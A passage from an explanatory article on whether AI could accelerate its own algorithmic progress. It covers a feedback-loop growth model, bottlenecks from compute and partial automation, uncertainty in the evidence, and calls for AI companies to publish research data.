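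A loop of 0.6 can still matter a great deal. In their model, if its strength stayed constant, the long-run growth rate of algorithmic efficiency would be

$$g = \frac{g_0}{1-f}$$

where $g_0$ is the rate without help from AI and $f$ is the strength of the loop. At 0.6, progress is 2.5 times as fast as it would be without the loop, and at 0.8 it is five times as fast. The companies could see a dramatic speed-up well before the loop reached one, but it would still depend on hiring more people and buying more chips.

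The gap between 9 and 15 percent is too small to be reassuring. The 9 percent comes from engineers' reported gains, and METR's 2025 trial found that developers overestimated theirs. A single point on Epoch's index is also small compared with the uncertainty in a score, which spans nearly seven points for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Two researchers who co-wrote the paper, writing for METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

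The loop could also strengthen for a while and then stall, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose training a model takes 100 days, 50 for each of two processes, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as fast cuts the total to 55 days, and making it a hundred times as fast cuts it to 50.5. The computing power available for experiments could also limit the loop. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90 percent of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments and other work that never went into a released model.

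They also show that AI could get rapidly better at improving algorithms without getting much better at most paid work. Algorithm improvements are easy to check automatically, unlike the results of much paid work. In that case the loop could exceed one while Stanford's indicators stayed neutral, and lag would not be the reason. Rising revenue also lets AI companies buy more chips, even if GDP hardly changes. That loop is already running, but it partly depends on outside money, because four of the five big technology companies now invest more than their operations bring in.

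The companies hold most of the data that would narrow these estimates. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people and computing, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. They found no public data on the computing that agents use to do research. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), similarly describes the evidence as almost entirely dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases" and warns that it may be difficult either to detect or to rule out an intelligence explosion in advance.
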